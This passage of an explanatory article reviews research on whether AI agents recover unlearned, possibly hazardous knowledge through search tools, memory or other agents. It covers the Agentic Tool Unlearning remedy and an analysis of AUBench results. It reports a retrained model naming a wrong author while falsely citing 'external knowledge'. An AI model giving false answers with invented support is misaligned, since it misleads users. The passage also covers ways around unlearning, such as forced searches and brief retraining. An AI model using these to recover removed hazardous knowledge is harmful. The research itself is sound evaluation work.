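In four of the five rows, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. But tools also helped the original model, so it is fairer to compare the two models when both have tools. With Qwen-3-4B, unlearning lowered the score with tools by 6.0 points on RWKU and 13.5 on MUSE Books, a little under half the drop without tools. With Qwen-3-8B, it lowered the score by only 0.7 points with tools, compared with 29.9 without them.

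The tools caused most of the recovery. When Chen and colleagues ran the unlearned Qwen-3-4B in the same agent software with the tools switched off, it scored 45.8 on RWKU, close to the 44.6 it had scored outside that software.

Not every recovered answer came from a search result. When asked without tools where Stephen King was born, one unlearned model said that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. When it ran as an agent, its search didn't return King's birthplace, but it still correctly answered "Portland, Maine", citing general knowledge. Unlearning had suppressed the answer without removing it from the weights.

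These tests probably exaggerate how easily an agent could recover a dangerous procedure. Facts about celebrities and best-selling novels are among the easiest to find online, and the researchers gave the agent databases chosen to match the questions. They also instructed it to use tools when unsure, and unlearned models are often unsure. A procedure that few websites publish would be harder to recover, but an agent could still find one that is easy to look up, however thoroughly the developer had removed it from the weights.

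### Can the model use what it finds?

A search helps only if the model can use the text it returns. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on filtered data could use it. Whether unlearned models can use it depends on the unlearning method. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) put forgotten facts about TOFU's fictional authors into the prompt and asked about them. Gemma-2B lost almost all its ability to answer after unlearning with RMU, and one such model only repeated a meaningless syllable. It lost much less with negative preference optimization, which fits the high scores of the agents with search tools.

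Peng and colleagues considered this loss a defect because they were thinking of harmless material, such as a user's own records. They added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for answering as the original model would when the prompt contains the deleted fact. This raised RMU's score on such questions from below 0.05 to 0.99 out of 1, while the model stayed about as poor at answering when the prompt left the fact out.

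A developer removing hazardous knowledge would want to leave that term out, because a model that can't use a hazardous web page offers some protection against search tools. That protection is weak once the weights are public, since brief retraining can reverse RMU. It also depends on how strongly the developer applies the unlearning. Training with a reversed loss made Gemma almost unable to use supplied facts, but in tests by Chen and colleagues, a model unlearned with a reversed loss still gained 15.3 points on RWKU from tools.

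### Training an agent not to look

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called *Agentic Tool Unlearning*. It begins with ordinary unlearning, then trains the model by trial and error while it has tools:

1. The model makes four attempts at a question and may call tools in each.
2. A second model, the judge, reads each attempt, including the tool calls and their results, and scores it.
3. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the unlearned version.

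For a question about forgotten material, a refusal or uninformative answer scores +1 and an ambiguous one +0.3. A risky search that exposes nothing scores −0.5. The score is −1 if related information appears anywhere in the attempt and −2 if the final response reveals the answer. On other questions, a correct answer scores +1 and a needless refusal −1, so the model can't do well by refusing everything or never using its tools.

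Suppose four attempts at a forbidden question score 1, −0.5, −1 and −2. Their average is −0.625 and their standard deviation is 1.25. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.3, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.1, which set how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. Training slightly encourages the second attempt, even though the model searched for the answer, because −0.5 is above the average. Once most attempts are refusals, training no longer encourages such an attempt.

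The extra training lowered Qwen-3-4B's score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5 on RWKU and from 29.8 to 15.8 on MUSE Books. The model's score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. The training also worked on the two larger models, and it still worked when the researchers replaced several search tools with similar ones.

This method trains the model to avoid the answers but deletes nothing, so they remain in web pages and databases. After training, the model still called a tool for 63.6% of the forbidden questions, down from 76.6%. When prompts forced it to search every time, its score reached 59.6 in the worst of five cases. The attackers in these tests controlled the prompts and tools but didn't retrain the model, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would undo the avoidance.

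False answers also lower the score, so they count as successful deletion. When asked who wrote a collection of stories by H. P. Lovecraft, the retrained model named Ramsey Campbell and added that "external knowledge" confirmed it. A retrained model could likewise give a biologist a false answer to a harmless question.

The size of the improvement also depended on the judge. The final RWKU score was 47.5 with the chosen judge, and 53.1 and 60.0 with two others. The chosen judge agreed most closely with human scorers, which is a good reason to use it, but it also gave the most favourable of the three results.

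### Did memory restore the facts in AUBench?

AUBench, which Lin and colleagues published in October 2026, tests three *channels* through which an agent can recover unlearned knowledge: weights, memory and tools. It uses TOFU's invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The models learn about all 200 authors, then unlearn ten. The researchers then test each model alone, with memory, with a search tool, and with both.

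Their worst-case measure of recoverability counts only the highest score. The table shows it for Qwen3-8B on the ten forgotten authors, using only the four conditions tested. Before unlearning, the model scored 43.6. *KL minimization* combines a reversed loss on the forgotten authors with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about the others.

| Unlearning method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both | Highest |
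|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL minimization | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 22.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 27.5 |

A developer who tested only the model would choose KL minimization, which is the worst of the three by the highest score.

Lin and colleagues interpret the rise from 16.8 to 30.1 as memory restoring access to the forgotten facts. But according to the caption of their diagram, neither the memory store nor the searchable profiles contain any record of the forgotten authors. Their description of the data, however, suggests that those records are present. The search collection holds 4,000 fact records, exactly enough for 20 facts about each of the 200 authors, and they built both it and the memories from the same profiles.

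The results for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, fit the caption better. After KL minimization, adding memory raised its score on the retained authors from 50.4 to 71.2, while its score on the ten it was meant to forget fell from 47.9 to 45.9. The model had forgotten very little, so it should have been able to use facts about those ten if the memory store had supplied any.

If the store held nothing about them, Qwen3-8B's score may have risen because the longer prompt brought out knowledge still in the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the prompt can recover supposedly unlearned knowledge from the same model. In one AUBench example, Qwen3-8B correctly mentioned that an author's mother was a zoologist when it had memory, but not without it.

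The other possibility is that its answers improved in form without containing more facts. The score measures word overlap, calculated as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. A 30-word response that shares ten words with a 20-word reference answer scores 20/50, or 40%, whether or not those words include the fact in question. In the zoologist example, a response that invented a childhood in Bangkok still scored 22.9%. KL minimization had also damaged Qwen3-8B's answers about retained authors. The score for those answers rose from 19.1 to 48.8 with memory and 63.0 with both memory and search, so the effect of the extra text wasn't limited to forgotten facts.

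Search results can't explain the final rise to 36.9 either, because the agent called the search tool for only 0.5% of the questions about forgotten authors. The low scores in the search column are also poor evidence of forgetting. After unlearning with gradient difference, for example, the agent with search gave an empty answer to 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, and its score on retained authors fell to 5.3.

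The study doesn't show that memory brought the facts back, because it lacks two comparisons. The researchers never ran the original model with memory, and their results don't include a model that had never learned about the ten authors. If such a model also scored about 37 with the same memory and tools, the rise would not be evidence of recovered facts. The experiment does show that an agent can score much higher on forgotten material than its model does alone, and that testing only the model can give the wrong ranking of methods.

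### Copies held by other agents

Neither experiment includes other agents. If agent A sent agent B a summary of note 7 before the operator deleted the note, A can get the summary back from B or from a memory they share. If a replica of the store was offline during the deletion, it could also restore the note when it reconnects. *Agentic Unlearning* acknowledges that its dependency tracking may miss information that passes between agents. Xu and colleagues found no study that tests plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together.

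If another company runs agent B, the operator may only be able to ask for a deletion. The company's confirmation is weak evidence, because the operator can't inspect the store. Technical checks may not prove deletion either. *Always-On Agents* cites work on unlearning in which a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass verification.

Xu and colleagues suggest reporting the share of known routes that were tested and the share that passed. If an operator lists four routes, tests three and finds two closed, the figures are 75% and 50%. This makes an untested route visible, but the percentages depend on how the operator divides the routes. Counting every website separately would change both figures without changing the agent. AUBench's highest score, reported with a list of the untested routes, is a better guide for a dangerous procedure.

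### Cleaning the store but not the model

The reverse case is a cleaned store attached to an unchanged model. If the store supplies a fact with probability *s* and the weights supply it with probability *w*, independently, deleting it from the store lowers the agent's chance of answering by

*s* × (1 − *w*)

With *s* = 90%, the drop is 85.5 percentage points if the weights supply the fact 5% of the time, but only 4.5 points if they supply it 95% of the time.

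The medical agent in *Agentic Unlearning* was close to the second situation, since removing its notes lowered its score on the forgotten questions by less than four points. The model had scored 78.4% on the same exam collection with no memory, so it had never depended on the notes for most of its answers.

Widely published facts are likely to be in the weights of a large model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts and estimated that leading ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had 95% to 98% of them in their weights. But the same models couldn't recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. If an operator deletes a public fact and checks with one quick question, the agent may answer wrongly even though it could still recall the fact by reasoning for longer. The operator may then conclude that the deletion worked.

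Deleting an item from the store makes more difference when the item is new. Knowledge in the weights stops when training ends, as *Evolve* (2026) points out, so a model can't have learned a procedure that appeared last month. The benefit may be temporary if the procedure is on the public web, because a search tool can find it now and the next model may learn it in training.

A deletion also matters more when the item is specific. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models without tools on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. Open models with fewer than 10 billion weights answered 5.48% of the questions completely on average, and the best open model with more than a trillion weights answered 52.38% completely. *PAIRS* (2025) reports that models are less reliable on exact numbers, dates and counts than on simple facts. If note 7 combines textbook steps with an unusual quantity,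 the agent may lose access to the quantity when the note is deleted but still have the steps in its weights.

Deletion is most effective for private items. If a laboratory's unpublished result is only in note 7, the agent can't recover it from the weights or a web search once the note is deleted. The operator still has to remove the summaries of the note and any copies sent to other agents, and keep the agent's records out of later training.

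Before deleting a note from an agent's memory store, an operator can test whether the agent could give the procedure without it. The operator disconnects the store and asks the agent about the item several times, with and without its other tools. If the agent still gives the procedure, deleting the note won't stop it from answering, though it would still protect against someone who copies the store's files.
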